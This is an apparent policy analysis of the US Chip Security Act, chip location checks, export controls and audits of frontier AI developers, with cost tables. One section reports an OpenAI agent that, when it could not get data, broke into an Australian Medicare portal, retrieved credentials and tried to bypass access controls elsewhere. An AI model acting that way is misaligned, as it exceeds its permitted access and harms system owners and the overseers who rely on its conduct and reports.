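**The technology is unproven.** In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Supporters answer that response-time checks already work on Nvidia's H100. Trade associations want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law can take effect. The Center for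 AI Safety Action Fund calls this demand a Catch-22, because companies have little reason to deploy the technology globally until a law requires it.

The word "untested" is partly fair, because nobody has published a large test against owners trying to cheat. "Infeasible" is much harder to defend, because the June text also accepts inspections, which companies already carry out. The text also limits the initial requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. This protects companies from having to use technology that does not exist, but an opponent could use the same words to argue for the weakest mechanism on the list. To settle such arguments, the department could test response-time checks during the 210 days before its report and pay some chip owners to try to fool them.

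In October 2026, Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by officials and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That statement covers only discovered cases, and BIS does not count the chips still on site, so a small number of known cases is a weak argument against starting to count.

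**A location check could create new security holes.** Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building backdoors and kill switches into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. He compared them to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the United States promoted in the 1990s and abandoned after researchers found flaws in it.

This is a strong argument against a kill switch but a weaker one against a location check, which cannot switch a chip off. A location check still carries risks. Its software has to communicate with a computer outside the data center, so a flaw in it could give an attacker a way in. A registry of every large group of AI chips would also interest spies and thieves. Supporters point out that chips already send out data about their temperature and power use, so location software could use existing connections.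 This reduces the amount of new software but does not protect the registry.

The June text requires the Secretary to consider these risks mainly when assessing later upgrades. Those assessments must cover whether a method could introduce new vulnerabilities and what it would cost to defeat the method on a large scale. The initial rules need only be "aligned with best practices in security, privacy, and export compliance". It would make more sense to require the fuller assessment before the first version, since a flaw in that version could affect every chip that used it.

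**Foreign buyers could lose trust.** In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20, but they also wanted to promote Chinese chips and might have discouraged the purchases anyway.

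Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centers was already near zero in August 2026, according to The Standard, so losing more of those buyers would now cost it little. The more serious risk is that buyers in Southeast Asia, the Gulf or Europe will choose chips from another country to avoid American monitoring. They would have to accept weaker chips or a less familiar system, which should keep most of them with Nvidia for now. This advantage would shrink if foreign chips improved, which the Act's annual review of foreign competition is supposed to detect.

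Some governments may welcome the checks. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose more about the companies that buy its chips, to help prevent unauthorized re-exports. When smugglers route chips through Malaysia, American officials restrict shipments to honest customers there as well, which hurts Malaysian data centers.

### Freer exports in return

Supporters of the Act argue that verified chips could be exported more freely. BIS often cannot tell a real data center from a shell company that will disappear after delivery, so it restricts both. If a customer could keep proving where its chips were, BIS could approve larger orders with less risk.

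The June text gives this argument limited support. The department's first report and its later reports on upgrades must include any recommendations for relaxing export controls on chips that have security mechanisms, depending on the country. But BIS would not have to relax any rule, so a chipmaker would have to pay for the mechanisms immediately without knowing whether exports would become easier.

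According to The Standard, the Commerce Department announced new limits in November 2026 on shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and other countries in the region. Chinese companies had been using data centers there to train AI models. Location checks alone could not justify lifting these limits, because they do not show who is using a chip. A data center would also have to prove who its customers were, perhaps by letting an auditor compare its customer records with its billing and network data.

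Congress could give buyers a stronger reason to cooperate by setting a deadline for BIS to decide applications for verified chips and requiring it to explain any refusal. This would take BIS some staff time, but the current text leaves that incentive to the department's discretion.

### Licensing the operation of chips

The Chip Security Act covers only chip tracking. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips and make each chip verify its licence before it could connect, Newsroom America reports. He told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up.

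An operating licence could be a short digital message that names one chip and an expiry date, signed with a key that the licensing authority keeps secret. A licence that lasts 90 days might work like this:

1. The owner shows the authority that the chip is at its approved site, for example by passing a response-time check.
2. The authority signs a licence for that chip and sends it to the owner.
3. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key stored inside it, then runs normally.
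4. Before the 90 days are over, the owner passes another check and gets a new licence. Without one, the chip stops working or runs much more slowly.

This system would remove the main advantage of keeping a diverted chip offline. Under the Chip Security Act, a chip that never answers a landmark server can keep working in China for years, but under this system it would stop within 90 days, even if no inspector looked for it. To keep it running, the smuggler would have to defeat the chip's protection or fool the location check every time the licence expired.

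The same feature creates the greatest danger. If the authority's servers were down until licences expired, honest customers' chips would stop too. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences to smuggled chips, and someone who took over the authority could refuse to renew everyone else's. Longer licences would give the authority more time to recover from a failure, but they would also let smugglers use diverted chips for longer, and a one-year licence would be long enough for several large training runs.

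Foreign governments would also have a political objection, because a hospital or ministry that relied on licensed chips would depend on the United States to renew the licences, even if it had broken no rule. Splitting the signing key among several countries could prevent one government from issuing or refusing licences alone, but the countries would then have to agree on who deserved one. Existing chips might also lack the secure hardware needed to enforce a licence against a determined owner, so a strong version of licensing would probably apply only to future chips.

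## What compliance would cost developers, chipmakers and data centres

Response-time checks would add very little to the cost of owning an AI chip, though the published estimates leave out most of the work of following up alarms. An audit of a frontier developer would take months of work by highly paid people and might cost several million dollars, which the largest developers could easily afford. Audit prices are harder to find, so the audit figures here are rough calculations from staff time.

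### Two estimates for the landmark servers

To run response-time checks, chipmakers would have to update their chips' firmware and operate or rent a network of landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Two years earlier, IAPS had estimated that the whole system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still gave that lower figure in April 2026.

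Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2024 report for their numbers. But their range for the servers matches, and probably comes from, another IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each.

| | 2024 estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Number of servers | Several dozen at most | 100 to 500 |
| Set-up cost per server | $1,500 to $3,000 | Not separate |
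| Yearly cost per server | $2,000 to $6,500 | About $25,000 |
| Total | Under $1 million for set-up and several years | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year |

Set-up for 36 servers would cost $54,000 to $108,000, and each year would add $72,000 to $234,000. Over three years that comes to between $270,000 and $810,000, which matches the 2024 total. IAPS called its prices per server "extremely tentative".

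The number of servers needed depends on what officials want to know. Locating a chip to within about 100 km takes many more servers than showing that it is outside China and Russia. The higher price per server would also be reasonable if it included strong protection against break-ins. The unsigned implementation brief suggests renting servers from cloud providers to save money, but the network would then depend on those providers' security.

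### The cost per chip

At the upper estimate of $12.5 million a year, the servers would cost $125 per chip each year if the network covered 100,000 chips, roughly the number Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers, and $12.50 if it covered a million. By comparison, an H100 running at full power all year uses about $600 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia could also pay for the servers itself. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 CNAS report by Grunewald and Fist, gives Nvidia's net income in fiscal year 2024 as $30 billion, which is 2,400 times the upper estimate.

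These figures cover only firmware and servers. Data centres would also have to open their firewalls to the landmark servers, keep a registry up to date and explain why particular chips had stopped responding. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argues that honest companies would bear most of this burden, including the time spent reporting false alarms.

False alarms could easily cost more than the landmark servers. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips failed a check each month for innocent reasons, and each failure took an hour to explain at $100 an hour, the cost would be $1.2 million a year, or $12 per chip. If half the chips failed, as IAPS feared might happen under its strictest assumption about signal speed, the cost would be $60 million a year, or $600 per chip. The real cost would probably be lower, because one faulty connection can explain hundreds of failures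 at the same site. Even so, saving a few million dollars on servers would be a mistake if it caused many more false alarms.

### Visits and returned chips

In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that response-time checks were the cheapest way to verify chips' locations. Avellar and Grunewald describe on-site inspections as "labor-intensive and costly" and expect video inspections to cost less.

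An inspection visit would cost roughly $24,000, before counting the customer's own staff. This assumes that two inspectors each spend five days on the trip and two days on preparation and the report, for a total of 14 working days. At $240,000 a year for each inspector and 220 working days a year, their time costs about $15,000. Travel adds $9,000.

A $24,000 inspection visit works out to $3 per chip at a data center with 8,000 chips and $400 per chip at a reseller with 60. The landmark network would cost as much each year as roughly 100 to 520 visits. If all exported chips were in a few dozen large data centers, visiting each one annually would be cheaper than running the network. But exporters also sell to many small customers, and 2,000 visits would cost $48 million. CSET's ranking is right for this market of many small customers, which is also where smugglers are hardest to find. Response-time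 checks can also run every day, whereas chips could disappear the day after an inspector leaves.

Staff numbers are a tighter limit than money. BIS has a single export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*. If each visit takes 14 working days, one person could handle about 16 a year. Exporters already inspect some customers' sites, and CNAS expects response-time checks to replace some or all of those visits, which would offset part of the cost.

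Asking owners to send chips to a US embassy saves inspectors a trip but is expensive for large samples. If each chip needs $500 of shipping and insurance, $200 of a technician's time and half a day of an official's time, each return would cost about $1,250, plus the embassies' spending on storage and staff training. Even without that spending, 20 returns would cost slightly more than a visit, and 300 would cost $375,000. Inspectors could check all 300 chips in one visit if the site were well organized. Returns therefore make most sense for a handful of chips, or for surprise checks between visits.

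### What the Congressional Budget Office priced

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, projects in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (May 2026) that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees to carry out the bill, at an average of $240,000 a year each. Their pay and benefits would total $12 million over fiscal years 2026 to 2031, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

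These employees would write the rules, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. Their tasks would not include inspecting data centers abroad or running a registry or landmark servers. Ten people cost about $2.4 million a year, or roughly 0.5 percent of the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS for fiscal year 2027. If BIS had to do many of the checks itself, it would need far more staff.

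CBO also found that the bill would impose a mandate on private companies costing less than $214 million a year. That figure is the threshold in a federal law that requires CBO to say whether a bill would place expensive duties on companies, not an estimate of what the location checks would cost. The mandate it assessed covers only companies that help to make, sell or transfer the chips but do not need an export licence. They would have to give the Commerce Department information when it asked. CBO expects them to have this information already, so the mandate may cost far less than $214 million.

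Companies that need an export licence would bear most of the cost of the checks. CBO did not count that cost because nobody is entitled to an export licence, so the law does not treat new licence conditions as mandates. Its estimate therefore excludes what chipmakers would pay for firmware and servers, and what their customers would pay for inspections.

The estimate is also somewhat out of date, because CBO examined the version that a House committee approved in March, before the June amendment. It predates the November limits on chip shipments to Southeast Asia, which also require licences for exports to Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies, so BIS will probably have many more licence applications to process even if the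 Chip Security Act fails.

The June text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require the Commerce Department to analyze the potential costs of the security mechanisms and recommend cost-effective ones. Congress would get that analysis only after passing the law.

Fines could pay for some enforcement. CNAS calculated that civil penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the $122 million increase that the White House requested for BIS for fiscal year 2026. But CBO expected the Chip Security Act to lead to penalties for very few additional people and companies, and to change federal revenue by less than $500,000 over a decade. CBO's caution seems sensible, because BIS often struggles to collect fines from foreign smugglers, especially shell companies that have disappeared.

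### A rough price for an audit

There is no cost estimate for audits comparable to the IAPS estimate. Neither Illinois nor California sets an audit fee. METR's evaluations show how much time such work takes, but they were unpaid, so they don't show what a commercial firm would charge.

The figures in this table are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that an auditor costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, and that the developer's staff spend half as much time on the audit as the auditors do but cost twice as much per person. Brundage and colleagues suggest durations for the assurance levels, but the team sizes are guesses.

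| | Auditors | Auditors' time | Developer's time | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 4 for two months | $0.33 million | $0.33 million | $0.4 million | $1.1 million |
| Illinois compliance audit | 5 for three months | $0.63 million | $0.63 million | None | $1.3 million |
| AAL-2 | 10 for six months | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| AAL-3, each year | 25 all year | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | $5 million | $30 million |

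The computing allowance for AAL-1 matches the credits that investigators of the Hugging Face attack used in six days. Auditors who relied less on AI to read transcripts would need less computing. The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and they depend most on auditors' pay. If auditors cost $1 million a year each, the AAL-2 audit would cost $8.5 million.

An AAL-2 audit would cost a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue about 0.01 percent of that revenue, and an AAL-3 audit would cost 0.06 percent. A company just above the $500 million threshold would spend 1.2 percent of its revenue on AAL-2 and 6 percent on AAL-3.

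Financial auditing gives a reason to expect early cost estimates to be too low. In 2003, the US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's new rules on internal controls would cost companies about $91,000 a year each. A Financial Executives International survey of 217 fairly large companies later put the average first-year cost at about $4.4 million. The figures are not fully comparable, because the Commission's estimate left out the outside auditor's work and included many smaller companies. But auditors' fees were less than a third of the surveyed cost, and most of the rest went on the companies' own staff and on consultants. Costs fell over the next few years as companies and auditors got used to the work.

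Security audits can be much cheaper. Many software companies pay less than $100,000 for a SOC 2 examination, a common outside check on their security controls. Auditors can do these examinations fairly quickly because they use published criteria and perform similar tests for many clients. The first audits of frontier developers will have neither advantage, so they will probably cost more than later ones.

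By this calculation, the Illinois audit costs slightly more than the maximum $1 million fine for a first violation, so a developer that cared only about money might skip its first audit. Fines of up to $3 million for later violations make this a poor long-term plan, and most developers would also worry about their reputation.

### Compared with current disclosure

If a developer needs four people at $500,000 a year each to meet the current disclosure rules, it spends $2 million a year on compliance, not counting the safety tests. An Illinois audit would add more than $1 million to that, and an AAL-2 audit would add $6 million.

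Developers run many of the safety tests for their own purposes, so counting them as a cost of disclosure or auditing would be misleading. But an auditor may find a test too weak and recommend a better one. For a careless developer, fixing such problems could cost far more than the audit. Prompting these fixes is arguably the purpose of the audit, but a company deciding whether to volunteer for one will still count them as a cost.

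Export paperwork already contains much of the information needed for a chip registry. CNAS proposes that owners report whenever more than 100 chips change owner or location within three months. It expects the cost to be minor, since large sellers could automate the reports and small distributors could write theirs by hand. The reports would be cheaper than inspections, but smugglers could lie in them.

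### Delays, leaks and repeated audits

Delaying a release could cost a developer much more than the audit. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in annual revenue and expects a new model to increase it by 10 percent. Each week of delay would then cost almost $100 million in sales. The developer might make some of these sales later, but others could go to a competitor. The annual audits in Illinois do not delay releases because a developer can release a model before an audit is finished. The mandatory pre-release testing that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed would delay them. A deadline for the testers would limit the cost, though they might then miss problems that take longer to find.

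Outside access also creates a security risk, because each auditor who can see a developer's secrets is another person a spy could bribe or hack. If access raised the chance of losing a model worth $1 billion by one in a thousand, the expected loss would be $1 million, nearly the cost of an AAL-1 audit. Restricted laptops and on-site work reduce the risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (specialists hired to break into their systems). The risk justifies strict security rules but is a weak reason to refuse access altogether. An audit could also reduce the overall risk by exposing weak protection of model weights.

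Developers may face several checks at once. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes overlapping American proposals from state legislators, Congress, the White House and industry, and the EU has its own rules. An audit for Illinois would not meet the European code's call for outside testing of models, and Illinois can recognize only federal rules as equivalent to its own. Three separate audits at the AAL-2 price would cost $18 million. If 60 percent of the work were the same and the auditors did it only once, the total would fall to about $11 million. Regulators could make this possible by accepting a common set of evidence, even if each wanted its own conclusions. Auditors should still repeat some important tests, because a second auditor might catch the first one's mistake.

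There may also be too few auditors at any price. With the team sizes in the table, AAL-2 audits of ten developers would need 50 full-time auditors, and AAL-3 audits would need 250. If several laws began requiring audits in the same year, auditors' pay would rise much faster than the number of qualified people. Some auditors would come from research groups or the developers' own safety teams, which would then have fewer people for their own work. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation program and a separate body to oversee auditors, and both would also need experts and money.

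### Smaller companies

Most small AI developers would not have to pay for an audit under current law, because the Illinois requirement applies only above a revenue threshold. The burden is heaviest for companies just above the threshold, because an audit costs them about as much as it costs a much larger company. Auditors would need less time at a firm with fewer models and departments, but they would still have to learn how its systems worked.

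The AAL-1 baseline that Brundage and colleagues recommend could also cover a small company with a very capable model, because they count any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best as frontier AI. For a company with $20 million in revenue, a $1.1 million AAL-1 audit would cost 5.5 percent of revenue. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI systems, with especially strict requirements in areas such as health and defense. A small company could therefore need an audit to win a contract even if the law did not require one. Public grants or a cheaper, narrower audit would help, though a narrower audit would give the buyer less information.

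Small chipmakers have a similar problem because firmware and landmark servers cost about the same for 2,000 chips as for a million. A start-up that exported 2,000 covered chips and built its own network at the lower estimate of $2.5 million a year would pay $1,250 per chip a year. Using a network that already covered a million chips would cost it only a few dollars per chip, plus its firmware work. If Nvidia owned that network, the start-up would depend on its largest competitor, so BIS or an independent operator would be a better choice.

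For small data centers, staff time would be a bigger burden than the servers. A company with 60 chips and no compliance department might need its only network engineer to find out why several had stopped responding to location checks. BIS could give such customers more time to reply and a simple way to report a failed chip. It could not safely exempt them, because smugglers could then split a large order among many small companies.

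## Disclosure, audits and location checks compared, and the order of introducing them

Audits examine what a developer does, while location checks examine where exported chips are and cannot show what the chips are computing or who is renting them. Disclosure rules are closer to audits, since both concern developers and an auditor usually starts from something the developer has disclosed.

| | Disclosure rule | Third-party audit | Location check |
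|---|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | What a developer says about its models, practices and incidents | Whether those statements are true and, in some audits, whether the practices are good enough | Whether a chip is at its approved site, or at least outside forbidden countries |
| About whom | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Owners of exported chips |
| On whose word | The developer's | The auditor's, though the developer supplies most of the evidence | A chip's signed answer, an inspector's count or a company's attestation |
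| How soon | At release, or within days of discovering an incident | After months of work, and yearly in Illinois from 2028 | Within a day for a chip that answers daily, or at the next inspection |

### A developer that breaks its own policy

Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework that its AI agents will have no internet access during hacking tests. In March 2028, one team connects them anyway to save time, and nothing goes wrong.

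A disclosure rule would probably not reveal this. The framework on the company's website would look the same, and there would be no incident to report. An employee could tell the Attorney General, but officials would otherwise have no reason to ask.

An Illinois auditor would have a good chance of finding out, because network settings leave records and the auditor has to check whether the developer followed its framework. If the auditor started in September and delivered the report in December, the developer would have to publish a high-level summary by January 2029, about ten months after the breach. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the 30-day deadline for that summary. State officials could ask for the full report. The developer must keep it for the life of the model plus five years, according to Levi and colleagues,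 so it could still matter in a later lawsuit. An embedded evaluator might hear about the connection within days.

A location check would never reveal it, because the chips would be in the same building whether the agents were online or not.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent ran on an experimental internal model without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reproduces much of the company's explanation. OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into the server and searched internal files for them.

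Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs | 54 |
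| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff first see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His criticism is fair, although the government took nine days to tell his office after OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public.

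The incident definitions now in law would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach at all. California's SB 53, the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm.
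- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's agent got around blocks on an Australian server. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but nothing published so far suggests that it deceived the company. Nobody was hurt, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

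The New York and Illinois laws, which start on January 1, 2027, would probably lead to the same answer. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three states' definitions nearly identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to the other two.

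If the breach had qualified, a report would have been due by August 27 under California's 15-day deadline, or by August 15 under the 72-hour deadline in the other two states. Both dates are earlier than OpenAI's email. But these deadlines run from the day the developer learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the first 54 days, before OpenAI learned of the breach. The report would also have gone to an American state office, and none of the three laws requires a developer to tell the owner of the system its model entered.

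The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to covering the case, because it calls for a report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days even if nobody is physically harmed. It is unclear whether a low-impact intrusion counts as serious, or whether the code covers an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release. A report under the code would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels. In Australia, a briefing for the responsible minister concluded that the breach had no regulatory implications. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

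OpenAI's account also changed. Its September 10 email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and the version Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Marles had described the agents' visits to three other Australian websites as "entirely normal", but OpenAI's statement said that agents had tried and failed to bypass access controls at one of them and had used an exposed access key to query another. Early accounts of an intrusion are often honest mistakes, but the Australian government had to rely on OpenAI for much of what it knew.

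An audit that looked for past intrusions would probably have missed this one. If one run in a million involved a break-in, a random sample of 10,000 runs would have about a 1 percent chance of including one. Auditors would do better to test the controls. For example, they could give an agent a difficult research question and a dummy website with a security flaw, then check whether the network blocked the attack and whether anyone received an alert. Such a test before June might have prevented the breach. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarizes Illinois's requirement that frameworks address risks from using models inside the company, so an auditor there would have some reason to examine internal agents. A location check would not have revealed the breach, because it shows where chips are and the problem was what the model did on them.

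OpenAI found the breach because the Hugging Face attack in July prompted it to review earlier runs, so Australia might still not know about the breach if that attack hadn't happened.

### Chips that move after an approved sale

Suppose a Malaysian company with a valid export licence receives 2,000 chips on March 1, 2028, and sends them to China a week later. Disclosure rules for frontier developers do not apply to this company, and auditors of those developers would have no reason to visit it. Its export papers would still look correct.

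If BIS required each chip to respond to a landmark server within 60 days of delivery, officials would see by April 30 that the chips had not responded. If the company had installed the chips first and they had been responding daily, officials could notice the day after the responses stopped. With yearly inspections, officials might not find out for a year, or longer if the inspectors accepted replicas as the real chips. With company attestations alone, officials might never suspect a dishonest buyer's claim. The Chip Security Act leaves the choice among these methods to the Commerce Department.

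Investigators now tend to be much slower. Many of the Super Micro servers allegedly went to China in spring 2025, and prosecutors announced charges about ten months later, in March 2026. In November 2025, the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals over chips that allegedly went through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

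A warehouse worker could report chip smuggling sooner than any of these checks would detect it. The Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their information. BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Whistleblowers would receive nothing if the fine could not be collected, for example because the shell company that owed it had disappeared.

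### Chips that stay put and work for someone else

If the Malaysian company kept its 2,000 chips and rented them to a Chinese AI developer over the internet, it would pass every location check. The chips would respond on time, inspectors would find all of them, and an attestation that they were accounted for would be true.

This kind of rental was already large when the US government began trying to limit it. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis named ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. In May 2025, BIS told suppliers to treat training AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible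 weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 goes much further. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data center anywhere will give a company based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to decide which chips to control. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to one data center or to several linked ones. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts renting them out in this way, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. Existing providers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones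 Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

The limit itself looks sensible, because 750 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would take almost 11 years to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in the state laws. To finish in four months, a developer would need about 32 clusters of that size, and using them for one training run would probably make them "linked".

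Enforcement is harder because it depends on what data centers know and report about their customers. A data center's refusal to answer a supplier's questions counts as a warning sign, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the supplier is then presumed to know of a forbidden use. But a Chinese developer could rent through a company whose ownership papers raise no suspicion. The rule is in effect a disclosure rule for data centers, and BIS would need someone to compare their customer lists with payments and network traffic. The AI Overwatch Act would also restrict remote access, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

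### The argument for staging

Supporters of a staged approach think governments should start with disclosure because governments do not yet know enough to regulate well. The Ziosi report calls this an "evidence dilemma", since acting too early may lock in ineffective rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says California's answer is to start with structured transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. The full argument is that disclosure builds evidence, evidence allows officials to write standards, standards make audits meaningful, and hardware checks have to wait until the technology is mature.

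Disclosure provides some evidence. Before SB 53, a developer could decline to publish a framework, which would have left an auditor with fewer specific promises to check. But companies decide what to measure, and the Medicare breach falls outside the incident definitions. The public learned about the breach from OpenAI's review and from Australian politicians. The Ziosi report accepts that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

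Evidence helps officials write standards, but it is not enough. A hundred published frameworks might show that most developers test for biological risks, without showing which test score is safe. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about technical rules in general. Officials might confirm that a model scored below a limit and still need a separate analysis of whether that limit addresses the danger. Much of that analysis comes from researchers who design better tests, and they can begin without a disclosure law.

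Audits need standards if the auditor has to judge whether a developer is safe enough. Auditors need much less guidance from standards to establish whether a test finished before a release or whether agents had internet access. Auditing can also begin before standards exist and help produce them. In 1933 Congress began requiring audited accounts from companies that sold securities to the public, but American accountants did not adopt their "generally accepted auditing standards" until the late 1940s. Investors got some poor audits in the meantime, but the profession learned from them.

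The premise about hardware is the weakest. Inspectors can count chips and request signatures from them without any new technology, and response-time checks have worked on an H100. The defense against a skilled owner who cheats is still immature, which is a reason to combine several checks and test them hard. Location checks also don't depend on the other three premises. BIS learns nothing about a missing chip from a developer's safety framework, so it has no reason to wait for better frameworks.

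### Objections from two sides

People who want audits to start now argue that unchecked disclosures are too unreliable to build on, since any errors in them will carry over into standards based on them. Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading AI companies fell short of promises to invest in safety, suppressed whistleblowers and rushed out products. Delay is also risky when models change so quickly. The audits that legislators dropped from SB 53 would have started only in 2030, after several more generations of models.

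This argument is persuasive for audits of facts but less so for full audits of whether a developer is safe, because there are too few qualified auditors and they don't agree on what to measure. Legislators could immediately require narrow audits of test dates, access records, which model the developer tested and whether its incident reports were accurate. They could add judgments about safety as tests improve. This would still introduce requirements in stages, but the stages would be within auditing, so the public wouldn't have to wait years before anyone checks a claim.

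Both checks may favor large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers, auditors and landmark servers over more revenue. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. OpenAI may like rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet, or it may simply prefer one set of rules to fifty. The current laws mostly avoid the problem by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The problem is more serious for small chipmakers and data centers, because the Chip Security Act has no such exemption.

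The better objection is that these checks can give false assurance. A developer could pass a compliance audit because it had committed to almost nothing in its framework, then advertise the result as proof of safety. A data center could have a perfect location record while training models for a company that American law is meant to keep from using such chips. Both results would be accurate, but if officials relaxed because of them, the public could end up worse informed than with no check at all. Auditors can reduce this risk by stating prominently what they did not examine. BIS should not treat a good location record for chips as evidence of lawful use.

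### How events departed from the sequence

California's legislature first passed a bill that included mandatory audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened a working group, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The California Assembly analysis calls the resulting bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The decision to start with disclosure therefore depended partly on what the governor was willing to sign, as well as on the argument about evidence.

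Illinois then passed a law requiring audits about six months after SB 53 took effect, before California was due to publish its first annual summary of incidents, so Illinois legislators can hardly have been waiting for evidence from disclosure. Within the law, audits still come second, starting a year after the other main duties begin in January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators access before anyone had settled the standards for auditing developers.

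Chip rules have developed separately, mostly in response to scandal. In November, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren cited the allegations about Nvidia when they called for the AI Overwatch Act, and Representative Bill Foster shared news of Nvidia's internal investigation as he urged Congress to finish the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times. BIS put its rule on remote access into force three days after releasing it and is collecting comments while it is in effect. If the president signs the Chip Security Act on December 31, 2026, its final rule will be due one day before the Illinois audit requirement begins.

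### Use in an international agreement

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would allow a frontier model into wide use until tests showed that it would not help people build weapons of mass destruction. Each would worry that the other was cheating, because a country that complied while the other cheated could fall behind.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors checking such an agreement have to confirm that the computing each country declares follows the rules, and that there is no large undeclared computing. Audits would mainly help with the first task. Auditors from both sides, or from a body both trusted, would confirm that a declared model came from the training run described and that its test results were genuine. Brundage and colleagues designed their highest assurance level for this use, and Brundage is also one of Baker's co-authors.

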